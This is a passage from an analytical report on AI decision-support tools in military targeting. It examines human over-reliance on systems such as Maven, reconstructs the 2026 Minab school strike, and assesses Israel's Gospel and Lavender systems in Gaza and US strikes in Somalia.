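Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that these systems structure the decision before a human takes part in it. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, similarly argue from reports of Israeli practice that software used in identifying, selecting and nominating targets can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions.

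Suppose an area contains 400 possible targets and the software lists 200 of them. The staff examine the list carefully, reject 150 and strike 50. People judged every strike, but nobody considered the 200 targets the software left out, some of which may have been more important or further from civilians. Anyone checking the log of approvals and rejections would find evidence of careful review but no sign of the missing targets.

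A target ranking can also be skewed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how developers might accidentally reward a system for finding targets that are easy to confirm, so that it ranks minor targets above important ones. Waiting another day and not striking are always options, but they have no obvious place in the weapon list, which ranks aircraft and firing units.

Target lists that people compile themselves also leave things out, probably more than lists made by software. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Analysts cannot list a launcher that appears only in images nobody has opened, so software that finds even half of the launchers in those images is an improvement.

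But two headquarters using the same model on the same images will overlook the same things, while two analysts tend to overlook different ones. The commander's list of high-payoff targets gives some protection. If the list includes ammunition depots and the model has found no working one, staff can ask why, because they know the enemy must keep its shells somewhere.

### Three reviewers and one record

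Suppose three people review each target, and each misses 20 percent of the errors. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a given error 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Of 1,000 wrong targets, eight would get through.

The calculation fails if the reviewers share a source. Suppose that 80 percent of errors are visible in the folder, such as coordinates that don't match the photograph, and the other 20 percent come from outdated records that look correct. Three diligent reviewers who read only the folder will each still miss 20 percent of the errors, but they will all miss the same ones, so 200 wrong targets get through instead of eight. A fourth reviewer with the same folder would catch none of these, but a telephone call to someone who knows the town might catch some.

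Real reviews probably fall between the two cases. If the reviewers check half of the targets independently and rely on the same record for the rest, about 10.4 percent of the errors get through.

Reviewers can also rely on each other. The lawyer sees that the folder has passed the intelligence section's quality control and takes the identification as settled. An intelligence officer with a small doubt lets the folder go because the lawyer and the board will look at it later. The commander sees several signatures and may count them as several confirmations that the sheds hold ammunition, although perhaps only one person checked. This is an inference, because no published experiment has tested it in a targeting cell. The closest evidence comes from Skitka's flight simulator, where pairs made no fewer errors than people working alone.

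This division of labour is deliberate and mostly sensible. A lawyer shouldn't spend the day rechecking the number of sheds, and a weapons specialist may know nothing about the town. But each person signs off on a different question, and the danger is that someone will treat all the signatures as approval of the same thing.

MSS reduces some errors but makes shared errors more likely. Palantir describes a live, synchronised view in which all users see the same battlefield. This removes the mistakes that came from conflicting spreadsheets, but it also removes the conflicts that could lead somebody to ask which version was right, so users have one less prompt to check the shared picture when it is wrong.

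### When the early steps speed up

The largest published time saving is in moving data. In the corps's first experiment, in 2020, it took 743 minutes to pass a target (an inflatable tank in the open) digitally from the system that found it to the unit that struck it. By 2024 the same transfer took less than a minute, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

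Woodcock and Dorsey object to treating such delays as waste, because friction gives people a chance to verify, doubt and make legal assessments. But if the 12 hours went on converting files and waiting for connections, nobody was checking anything, and the information was getting older. The friction helped only where the slow method made somebody look again, as when an operator had to retype coordinates.

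The bigger problem comes after the transfer. Suppose a headquarters has five lawyers who each spend ten minutes on a target. Together they can review 30 targets an hour, as many as the Army targeting officer could sign off without Maven. With Maven, the officer could sign off 80 an hour, and the headquarters would need 14 lawyers to keep up. Five would have less than four minutes per target. In practice a lawyer may not see every target, but the same arithmetic applies to the people who estimate collateral damage or watch live video. Speeding up parts of the cycle in this way encourages over-reliance on unverified output, according to Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI*.

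The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would give one person 3.6 seconds per decision. Twenty people would have 72 seconds per decision if each decision needed only one of them. If three people had to review every target, each would have 24 seconds per target.

These averages can overstate the pressure, because many decisions are easy. If the 20 people dismiss 900 of the 1,000 candidates at ten seconds per candidate, they use two and a half of their combined 20 hours and have ten and a half minutes for each of the remaining 100. A unit can therefore be both fast and fairly careful, but not if it accepts candidates as quickly as it dismisses them.

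The number of nominations matters even when the software is good. If 95 percent of nominations are correct, 100 nominations include five wrong ones and 1,000 include 50. Keeping the number of wrong nominations at five would require 99.5 percent accuracy. At 95 percent, later checks would have to catch ten times as many errors to stop the same proportion. But more nominations need not lead to more wrong strikes. A force that still strikes only 100 targets can choose the 100 with the best evidence, and may well make fewer mistakes than before.

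### Why strikes per day do not measure review time

US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, an average of one every 86 seconds. We can infer almost nothing from that rate about how long anyone spent checking each target, because many had been chosen in advance. If 100 people had worked ten hours a day for 20 days to prepare 1,000 targets, each target would have received 20 hours of work before the war began.

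Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports of about 5,000 targets in 96 hours and argue that at this tempo, outdated intelligence can lead to unlawful decisions before staff can verify it. Manson, in conversation with Bateman, distinguished targets that planners had already chosen from dynamic ones, which were moving or had not been selected beforehand. Woodcock and Dorsey may be right, but to establish that, outsiders would need to know more than the number of targets. They would also need to know what share were dynamic and how long staff spent on each. Manson has noted that to judge whether the checks are adequate, outsiders would need the military to disclose how long each decision takes and how many sources support it.

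Long preparation does not guarantee safety either. Analysts could have spent 20 careful hours on the depot four years ago, before the cooperative arrived, and none since. The useful figure is the time since someone last looked at the site for a planned target, and the time the staff had before the strike for a dynamic one.

### Does speed free people to think?

The best-known argument that speed removes judgment is Manson's account of an Army targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept". GZERO Media presents it as a sign that the ability to verify or cross-check is quietly eroding. But this is one person's experience, and nobody has published how many of the accepted items were wrong. Other staff may have reviewed them before any strike. The anecdote also leaves open a question Manson asked Bateman, which is whether users who disagree with the machine first doubt the machine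 or themselves.

Supporters reply that software takes over the drudgery and leaves people more time for judgment. CSIS concludes that MSS can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour. The strongest support for this is Cukor's remark that gathering data used to take 97 percent of staff time. That is a rough recollection by someone who championed the system, but it is enough to suggest that the potential time savings are large.

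On Cukor's figures, an analyst working a ten-hour shift spends 582 minutes gathering information and 18 minutes thinking. If software cut the gathering by 90 percent, it would take about 58 minutes for the same number of targets.

| Targets per shift | Time gathering | Time thinking | Thought per target, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as before | 58 minutes | 542 minutes | 30 times as much |
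| About eight times as many | 458 minutes | 142 minutes | The same |
| Ten times as many | 582 minutes | 18 minutes | One tenth |

With the same tool, staff can therefore give each target 30 times as much thought or a tenth as much, depending on how many targets the commander asks for. The 90 percent saving is an assumption, and a different figure would change the break-even point. But whatever the saving, a headquarters can increase its output until the benefit to judgment is gone.

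A command can also use the savings to cut staff. A CSET study of ammunition resupply and air tasking forecasts that decision support will make both processes faster and more flexible, with fewer people, while maintaining quality and human judgment. The tools do not fully exist yet, but the forecast is reasonable for air tasking, where planners spend days moving information between spreadsheets. However, analysts whose posts have been cut cannot use the time the software saves. The corps's comparison of 20 people with 2,000 suggests an impressive gain in efficiency, but it also means that far fewer people are in a position to notice something odd.

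There is little public evidence on how headquarters use the time they save. The targeting officer who could sign off more targets an hour with Maven used the saved time to do so. Some of the two minutes previously spent on each target may have gone on finding files, in which case the time spent thinking about each one could have stayed the same or even grown.

The optimistic reply holds when the commander limits the number of targets, or adds reviewers as that number grows, and when the time saved goes to people who can look at evidence the software did not use. An analyst with nine free hours but only the depot's old record would still have no way to find the mistake in it. Reviewers also need permission to hold a target back. These conditions are easiest to meet in deliberate targeting, where a building will usually still be there tomorrow, and hardest when a launcher is about to move.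 Even then, faster software can help by giving the watch officer five minutes with the video instead of one.

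## What went wrong in the strike on the school in Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force, and the main US targeting database still listed it as an IRGC facility. The mistake resembles the one in the depot example, where nobody had updated the record after civilians moved in.

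The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what the public knows about the military's decisions comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. The evidence about the site is much firmer, because commercial satellites photographed it for years.

### The school and the 2019 note

The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence went up between the building and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016. The nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. The walls were blue and pink. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), Bloomberg's reconstruction of the strike in the Los Angeles Times, dates the dividing walls to 2017 at the latest and mentions a 2018 image with a football pitch and play markings. Visual investigations cited by ProPublica found that maps had marked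 the building as a school since at least 2013.

At least one American analyst noticed the changes and logged remarks about them in 2019, officials told Bloomberg, but in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database that informs targeting. According to a US official in the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, the analyst had identified the building as a school. A remark about new walls would have given a later reader a reason to check the building again, but identifying it as a school should have been enough to take it off a target list. In either case, the people developing targets did not know about the analyst's remarks.

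Admiral Cooper of Central Command told Congress in May that the school was on an active IRGC cruise missile base, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. The Associated Press also places the school inside the same walled compound as the base, but separated from it by a fence. Some pupils were children of IRGC officers, and others were local children. The base may well have been a lawful target, but the school was a separate building and needed its own check.

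### From database entry to first-day target

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, gave Central Command data that coded the building as a military target. Officers there used this outdated data to create the strike coordinates, people briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times. Intelligence officers are supposed to update old DIA data with imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). The DIA had historically given Iran's navy a lower priority than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea, which may help to explain why nobody corrected the entry.

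Staff used satellite images that were seven years old and did not show the school, according to a June New York Times report cited in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. Yet an image from 2019 should have shown the pitch and the new walls. The picture may have been too coarse, or staff may have seen the school without recognising it. If nobody had examined the site since 2019, it was overdue for the revalidation that DIA rules reportedly require.

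Former military officials told Albergotti (2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that the compound was probably a deliberate target from a list the United States had built up over decades. Reviewers would normally have checked such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed an anomaly, they could ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new images. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone requested this comparison at Minab. The procedure has a weakness, because a reviewer who has only the old image will see no anomaly and so have no reason to request the comparison.

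In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. Officials told Bloomberg that this shortened the time for finalising targets. The IRGC's navy was high on Central Command's list. The school site, still classified as an IRGC facility, went into Maven with the other candidates and became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Bloomberg's account leaves open whether the recommendation came from an algorithm or from staff using the software to sort the list.

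In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare target lists, and Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. The work includes assessing how striking each target would serve the operation's objectives. An IRGC naval building would easily have met that standard, and a longer assessment would not have exposed the error unless someone had also asked what the building was now used for.

Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit planned targets is different from a rush during combat, especially when a country has chosen to start the operation. That distinction applies to Minab. The planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before Iran could respond, but they could have left a doubtful building off the first day's list and struck it later in the week.

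### The missing civilian-harm review

No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site before the strike, according to officials involved in the inquiry. Such reviews were optional but had become routine in recent years. They include mapping the civilian surroundings, assessing whether noncombatants are present and developing less risky ways to strike. The officials told Bloomberg that the site wasn't reviewed because of staff cuts and a decision to keep the specialists out of planning and operations.

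The Pentagon had assigned about 200 people to civilian-harm work, roughly 30 of them at its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, it cut about 90 percent of them, leaving fewer than 20. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Former personnel told ProPublica in March that the command had since refilled "a handful" of those posts for the Iran campaign, so the team may have had more than one person by then.

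As a rough illustration of what the cuts could mean, if each of 1,000 first-day targets took an hour to review, ten people working 40-hour weeks would need two and a half weeks, and one person would need 25 weeks. Even the full team would have had to start well before the war. Former personnel told ProPublica that, under the old arrangements, planning to protect civilians would have begun months ahead.

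The cuts also ended the centre's work on updating no-strike lists, according to Wes Bryant, who led its assessments of civilian harm until the Pentagon forced him out in 2025. But he told the Associated Press that the list was well known to be out of date while he worked there, so the larger staff had not fixed the problem. It is not publicly known whether the list included the school.

It is also unclear whether a review would have saved the school. Someone mapping the civilian surroundings would have had a good chance of finding it on public maps if they had looked beyond the target database. Existing targeting procedures failed at Minab, though critics of the programme argue that these procedures and the laws of war already protect civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate.

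### The strike and the death toll

The strike came on a school day during Ramadan. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and the school's staff started calling parents to ask them to collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that schools across the country would close. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own father was on the way. He heard the explosions ten minutes later.

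Two Tomahawks hit the school building and its grounds, according to Bloomberg, and a preschool teacher remembered two simultaneous sounds. The Associated Press could not verify how many munitions hit the school, but found from satellite images that the attack struck at least five buildings in the compound. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", so the missiles did not simply stray from the base next door. That conclusion fits the preliminary American finding about outdated coordinates.

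| Who supplies the figure | Deaths at the school | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Local doctors, on the evening of the strike | At least 108 | Bodies at the hospital, which the doctors thought an undercount |
| UN fact-finding mission | At least 156 | The mission's investigation |
| Airwars, a group in London that tracks civilian casualties | 157 to 168 | 157 people identified by name from open sources |
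| Iranian state media | 168 | Official count |
| Iranian officials, in March | At least 175 | Official statements |

Airwars has published the most detailed count. It identified 123 children killed, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents. It estimates that another 95 to 111 people were injured. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) reports the mission's minimum as 156 deaths, almost the same as Airwars' minimum.

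Some UN officials used higher figures, but these seem to repeat Iranian ones. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, spoke of "a reported 168" in OHCHR's *UN High Commisisoner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026). ABC Color's *Misión ONU pide investigar posibles crímenes de guerra y de lesa humanidad* (2026) gives 179 deaths, but that total includes a strike on the town of Lamerd the same day.

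Iran's government has used the official death toll of 168 as propaganda. The country's football players wore the number on pins when they arrived at the World Cup, and its negotiators named their team after it. This is a reason to prefer a list of names to the official toll, but the toll is within Airwars' range.

### Do the accounts of AI's part conflict?

In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had looked at whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame. The officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and described the strike as a common but sometimes devastating human error. A week later, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that the people who build target lists were to blame, because they had missed the changes in satellite images and the public information about the school.

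In September, officials directly involved in the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven. Some had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence behind a target. The officials could not explain where this expectation came from.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that military users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says.

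Most of these accounts are compatible. Old data explains why the label was wrong, and over-reliance on Maven helps explain why nobody corrected it. The officials who spoke in March said they did not yet know why nobody had double-checked the information. Over-reliance is also a human error, so blaming humans does not rule it out. Palantir's statement can also be true if the software did what the contract required but its users expected more.

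Sources still disagree about how much the technology contributed. The September account deserves more weight because its sources took part in an inquiry that was nearly complete, while the first officials spoke 11 days after the strike. But the later sources did not say how many staff relied too much on Maven, or at which step. Central Command and Palantir also have interests to protect, since Central Command looks somewhat better if its staff trusted a faulty assumption about software than if they simply failed to check, and Palantir has a product to defend.

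According to Bloomberg, the site went into Maven with its old classification, so the label was already wrong before Maven used it. Some coverage goes further than the evidence. Klare, for example, describes the list that included the school as AI-generated. The available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on the attack by itself, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out.

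Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have prevented it. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Software can run such a search, but Central Command already had Maven, and nobody has reported that it raised a warning.

After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. There are no public figures for how many they caught, how many they missed or how many false alarms they raised. An old record can be consistent and still be wrong, so to catch an error like the one at Minab, the functions would need a source that contradicted the record, such as a recent image or the 2019 note. They could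 also strengthen the expectation that contributed to the failure, because staff now have more reason to assume that Maven will warn them.

### Was it automation bias?

The strict definition requires contrary evidence that staff could reasonably have found and understood. Public maps and recent satellite images easily meet this requirement. The 2019 note probably does not, because it was in a separate system that targeting staff may not have searched or known about.

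For the error to count as automation bias, the workload must also have been manageable. A ten-minute search on each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or roughly 17 hours each for ten people. That is a lot of work in the last days before a war, but feasible for a headquarters of Central Command's size. An individual analyst may still have had too many targets to check before the deadline, and in that case the error would not be automation bias.

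It is harder to say what kind of error this was. Maven held a label that people had entered years before, and does not seem to have made a wrong identification of its own. If staff assumed the record was sound because they saw no warning, they made something like an omission error. But omission errors usually involve an alarm that exists and fails, and Palantir says that identifying such deficiencies was not its job. Staff who relied on a warning that Maven was not designed to give would have over-trusted the system, but also misunderstood what it did.

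People can make the same mistake without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because of outdated maps. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. Staff at Central Command might have trusted the DIA's label in much the same way even without Maven.

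The most likely explanation is that some staff showed the weak form of automation bias, meaning that they never looked at the contrary evidence, and that ordinary trust between agencies contributed much of the rest of the failure. There is no public evidence of the strong form, in which an analyst saw signs of a school and followed the system anyway. The Pentagon could largely settle the question by disclosing which images reviewers opened, how long they had and what they had been taught about Maven's checks.

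### The UN mission's conclusion

In a report published on 17 September, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. According to Reuters' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission considered the school a clearly identifiable civilian object and found no evidence of military use. It held that the US failure to update its databases and confirm that the building was a military objective amounted to more than negligence.

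Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, summarises this as a finding that the United States intentionally targeted the school building. That is accurate about the building, but readers could easily take it to mean that US forces knew it was a school. In the passages Anzalone quotes, the mission wrote that the United States acted "wilfully" in the sense of recklessly, meaning that its forces aimed at the building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. The report also notes that credible civil society organisations considered failures of verification, including outdated intelligence, the most likely explanation.

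The finding of recklessness partly conflicts with what officials told Bloomberg. Staff who believed that Maven would flag outdated records may have underestimated the risk rather than knowingly taken it. Others in the chain may have known that the records were old.

The mission had no access to Iran. For its full report, which also covers Iran's killing of protesters, it interviewed 73 witnesses, consulted experts, and studied satellite images, video and 75 Iranian government documents. Its chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that the findings capture only part of the violations, according to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). National or international prosecutors can use the findings, though the mission itself is not a court. The Pentagon declined to comment on an outside organisation's report, and a White House spokeswoman said that only Iran had committed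 war crimes in the conflict.

### The unreleased report

Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours of the strike that the United States was responsible. The full investigation began in March, and by September it had been nearly complete for several months. President Trump, who first blamed Iran, said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

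In October, Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon personnel they planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Almost three weeks after the 3 November elections, the government had still not announced the causes of the strike, according to an Atlantic article summarised in 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

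Members of Congress have repeatedly asked the Pentagon about the strike. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth to ask what part AI, including Maven, had played in identifying the school as a target. The Pentagon refused to answer publicly while the investigation continued. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that on 13 July Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded the findings within a week. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote again on 8 October. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, has said that Congress has not received enough information.

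The Pentagon could ignore these requests, but the annual defence policy bill may impose a binding requirement. The House Armed Services Committee's version would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final report within 30 days of completing the investigation. The Senate's draft also seeks to compel the release of the Minab report and other civilian-harm investigations. In mid-October, negotiators were still working on the final text, and the Pentagon was still calling the investigation ongoing.

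## What do Gaza and Somalia show about AI-supported targeting?

The Minab inquiry concerned a single strike, but critics of AI targeting more often point to whole campaigns, above all Israel's bombing of Gaza from October 2023 and American strikes in Somalia after Project Maven arrived there in December 2017. The evidence from Gaza is mostly testimony by intelligence officers, while that from Somalia is mostly a count of strikes and deaths. In both places, commanders loosened the rules on civilian harm within months of turning to AI, so it is hard to separate the effects of AI from those of the looser rules.

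### How Gospel and Lavender find targets

Israeli intelligence keeps a "target bank", a list of coordinates and people that the military may attack. According to *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), maintaining it used to be slow because analysts needed at least two independent sources for each target, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target. This Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted, draws on more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, many of them anonymous.

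Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other sites as targets. Hundreds of algorithms search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks for signs of things such as tunnels and rockets. One looks for a type of fabric that Hamas used to conceal digging for buried rockets. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank.

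Lavender recommends people as targets. It learns patterns in known militants' data and scores other Gazans by how closely their data match. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant raises the score, as does changing phones or addresses often. Somebody must choose the score above which a person counts as a suspected militant, and that threshold determines the list's length and how many mistakes it contains.

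+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* quotes the former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi as saying that analysts once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system, Gospel, produced 100 a day. Even so, Gospel does not seem to have determined the rate of bombing. In the first five days of the war Israel struck 2,687 targets, or about 540 a day, from a target bank built up over years. On 2 November the military announced that Gospel had helped it strike 12,000 targets. If that figure covers the whole war to that date, the average was about 440 a day. In 2014 and 2021, the air force struck 100 to 200 targets a day and ran out of worthwhile ones within three weeks. Gospel's main contribution was probably to keep the bombing going once the prewar target bank was used up.

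### The officers' allegations and the military's denial

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. They alleged that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and judged that 90 percent were correctly linked to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind it.

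One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to confirm that the person was a man. The militant groups' armed wings have no women, so a woman's voice meant the target was wrong. This check would catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his son or brother.

The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. The IDF's and the Post's versions both differ from the officers' on several points.

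| Question | +972 Magazine's officers | IDF | Dwoskin's sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A program that scores almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 | A database for cross-referencing intelligence, which does not predict who is a terrorist | A program that scores how likely a person is to be a militant |
| What check followed? | About 20 seconds, to confirm the target was male | An independent examination by an analyst | Three minutes to five hours; at times only the target's sex, or nothing |
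| How many civilian deaths could a strike on a junior militant cause? | Up to 15 or 20 | No blanket figure; commanders weigh each strike | About 15, according to the group Breaking the Silence |

The denial is hard to accept on the first point. In 2023 the head of the intelligence corps's AI centre said at Tel Aviv University that a machine found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and that staff ranked the results and set a threshold. On the second point the accounts may be compatible, because the IDF describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two versions and treats the vetting after the machine's initial identification as the open question.

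The 10 percent error rate applies only to the threshold that staff tested. The sample of 300 people was large enough that chance would move the result by only three or four percentage points either way. But a senior officer told +972 Magazine that when targets ran short, the army attacked at a lower threshold, and that under looser definitions the list began to include police and civil defence workers. Another source said that the data used to train Lavender had included civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives". If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct hits.

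### Did officers trust the machine, or follow the rules?

Kahn and colleagues conclude from the Post's account that early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. The second conclusion is well supported, but the first is too strong, because one of the Post's sources confirmed that at certain times the only required check was the target's sex. Practice probably varied between units and from week to week.

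The testimony supports both explanations. Commanders changed the policy by cutting the human intelligence required behind a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. Some poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division then attacked without any corroboration, which looks more like over-trust, or like carelessness that nobody stopped. The senior officer who spoke to +972 said that staff checked more at first, then checked less because the system kept getting it right. People in laboratory studies also check less when an aid is consistently accurate.

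The problem was over-trust if an officer was free to hold a target back for an hour to read the intelligence but saw no need, and the rules if superiors would have objected to the delay. Most of the testimony points to the rules. Officers said that they had to treat Lavender's output as if it were an order and that superiors shouted at them for more targets. An analyst who obeys such an order, even a bad one, does not show automation bias.

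Over-trust may have entered higher up, among the commanders who applied the result of one sample check to the entire list. Other senior commanders could not have favoured the machine's findings, because the reports they received did not distinguish an algorithm's conclusions from a human source's. Dwoskin quotes a former senior official who doubted that even the people preparing the reports knew the difference.

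The workload did not force the army to check so little either. The Post's sources said the targeting centre had about 300 soldiers and ran around the clock. If they had divided the 37,000 people among themselves and spent an hour on each, every soldier would have needed about 123 hours, or 12 ten-hour shifts. Five hours per person would have taken two months. These soldiers had other work too, including Gospel's recommendations, but a commander willing to strike more slowly could have had much more thorough checks.

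The two problems need different remedies. Better training and clearer displays might help an officer who trusts a score too much, but they would do little for one who has been ordered to accept it. Only a commander can raise the threshold, restore the second source or lower the number of civilian deaths that a strike is allowed to cause.

The number of bystanders an army permits each strike to kill may matter more than Lavender's mistakes. Suppose an army bombs 100 homes, ten of them because the software picked the wrong man, and each strike kills the targeted man and five bystanders. The strikes kill 510 civilians, including the ten misidentified men. With perfect identification, the army would bomb 90 homes and kill 450 civilians, 12 percent fewer. If it kept the faulty list but limited each strike to one bystander death, it would kill 110 civilians. These figures are invented, but whenever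 the permitted number is high, most of the civilians killed will be bystanders rather than misidentified targets.

Software also produced some of the estimates of how many bystanders would die. A soldier told the Post that one unit estimated how full a district was by counting the phones connected to a nearby cell tower and dividing by the district's usual population. The display turned green at 25 percent or less, which was enough to send a building to a commander for a decision. The count missed children without phones and anyone whose battery was dead. A district that was a quarter full could also have a few people in every building, or everybody still at home in one building out of four. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that the tool Israel used to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza similarly relied on phone locations.

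Later findings also suggest that the rules mattered more than the software. *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, a 2025 investigation by +972 and its partner Local Call that AURDIP republished, describes strikes on tunnels and fleeing vehicles in which the military did not know exactly who was there. One intelligence source said the military had bombed hostages by mistake. An army that accepts this much uncertainty can kill many civilians without a scoring program. Participants in the 2026 experiment on Israeli military personnel also tended to distrust AI recommendations. If officers in the war felt the same way, orders and pressure explain their approvals better than trust in AI does.

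AI still made the policy easier to carry out. In earlier wars, officers compiled a few dozen human targets by hand, nearly all of them senior. Once the army decided to pursue every member of Hamas's military wing at home, it needed a list of tens of thousands, which analysts could not have produced at the old pace. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the tools did more for speed than for accuracy. Without Lavender, the army might have killed fewer people in their homes, or might have bombed more tower blocks and tunnels instead.

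### Somalia before and after Maven

In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) compares American strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when Maven's computer vision reached the special forces at Baledogle airbase. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the comparison. The last row of the table is calculated from the first two.

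| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths comes from the increase in strikes. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike, which one or two bad incidents could explain. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153. If the risk per strike had not changed, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in four.

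The main question is why the United States struck more often, and looser rules for strikes are a strong explanation other than AI. In March 2017, about nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. According to *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026), the 2017 changes lowered the threshold for strikes and the certainty required about civilian casualties, and moved approval from the White House to lower levels of command. Each change could increase the number of strikes, the harm per strike or both.

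The timing of the strikes fits changes in the rules better than the introduction of Maven. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than triple the number the year before, and Maven didn't reach Baledogle until that first year was nearly over. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* reports 219 strikes in Somalia in Trump's first term, 51 under President Biden and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. Maven improved a great deal during Biden's presidency, so a three-quarters drop in strikes would be unlikely if Maven had been driving them.

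Special operators in Somalia may also have made little use of Maven at first, because they reportedly disconnected the early algorithms. The "before" period is also flawed, since about nine of its 24 months fall under the looser rules. Analyzing those months separately would help, although they contain few strikes. A better test would compare Somalia with a country where the rules changed in 2017 but Maven was not introduced.

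The death counts are also uncertain. In early 2020 Airwars estimated that American actions had killed 71 to 139 civilians in Somalia since 2007, while US Africa Command admitted to two, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* now gives 91 to 167 deaths over more than 18 years from incidents with fair reporting or American confirmation. The minimum for the four years in Shabibi's comparison is higher, at 104, so the comparison probably includes weaker reports. Hiiraan Online points out that reports of some alleged strikes rest on a single source or refer only generally to "international partners", which may not mean the United States.

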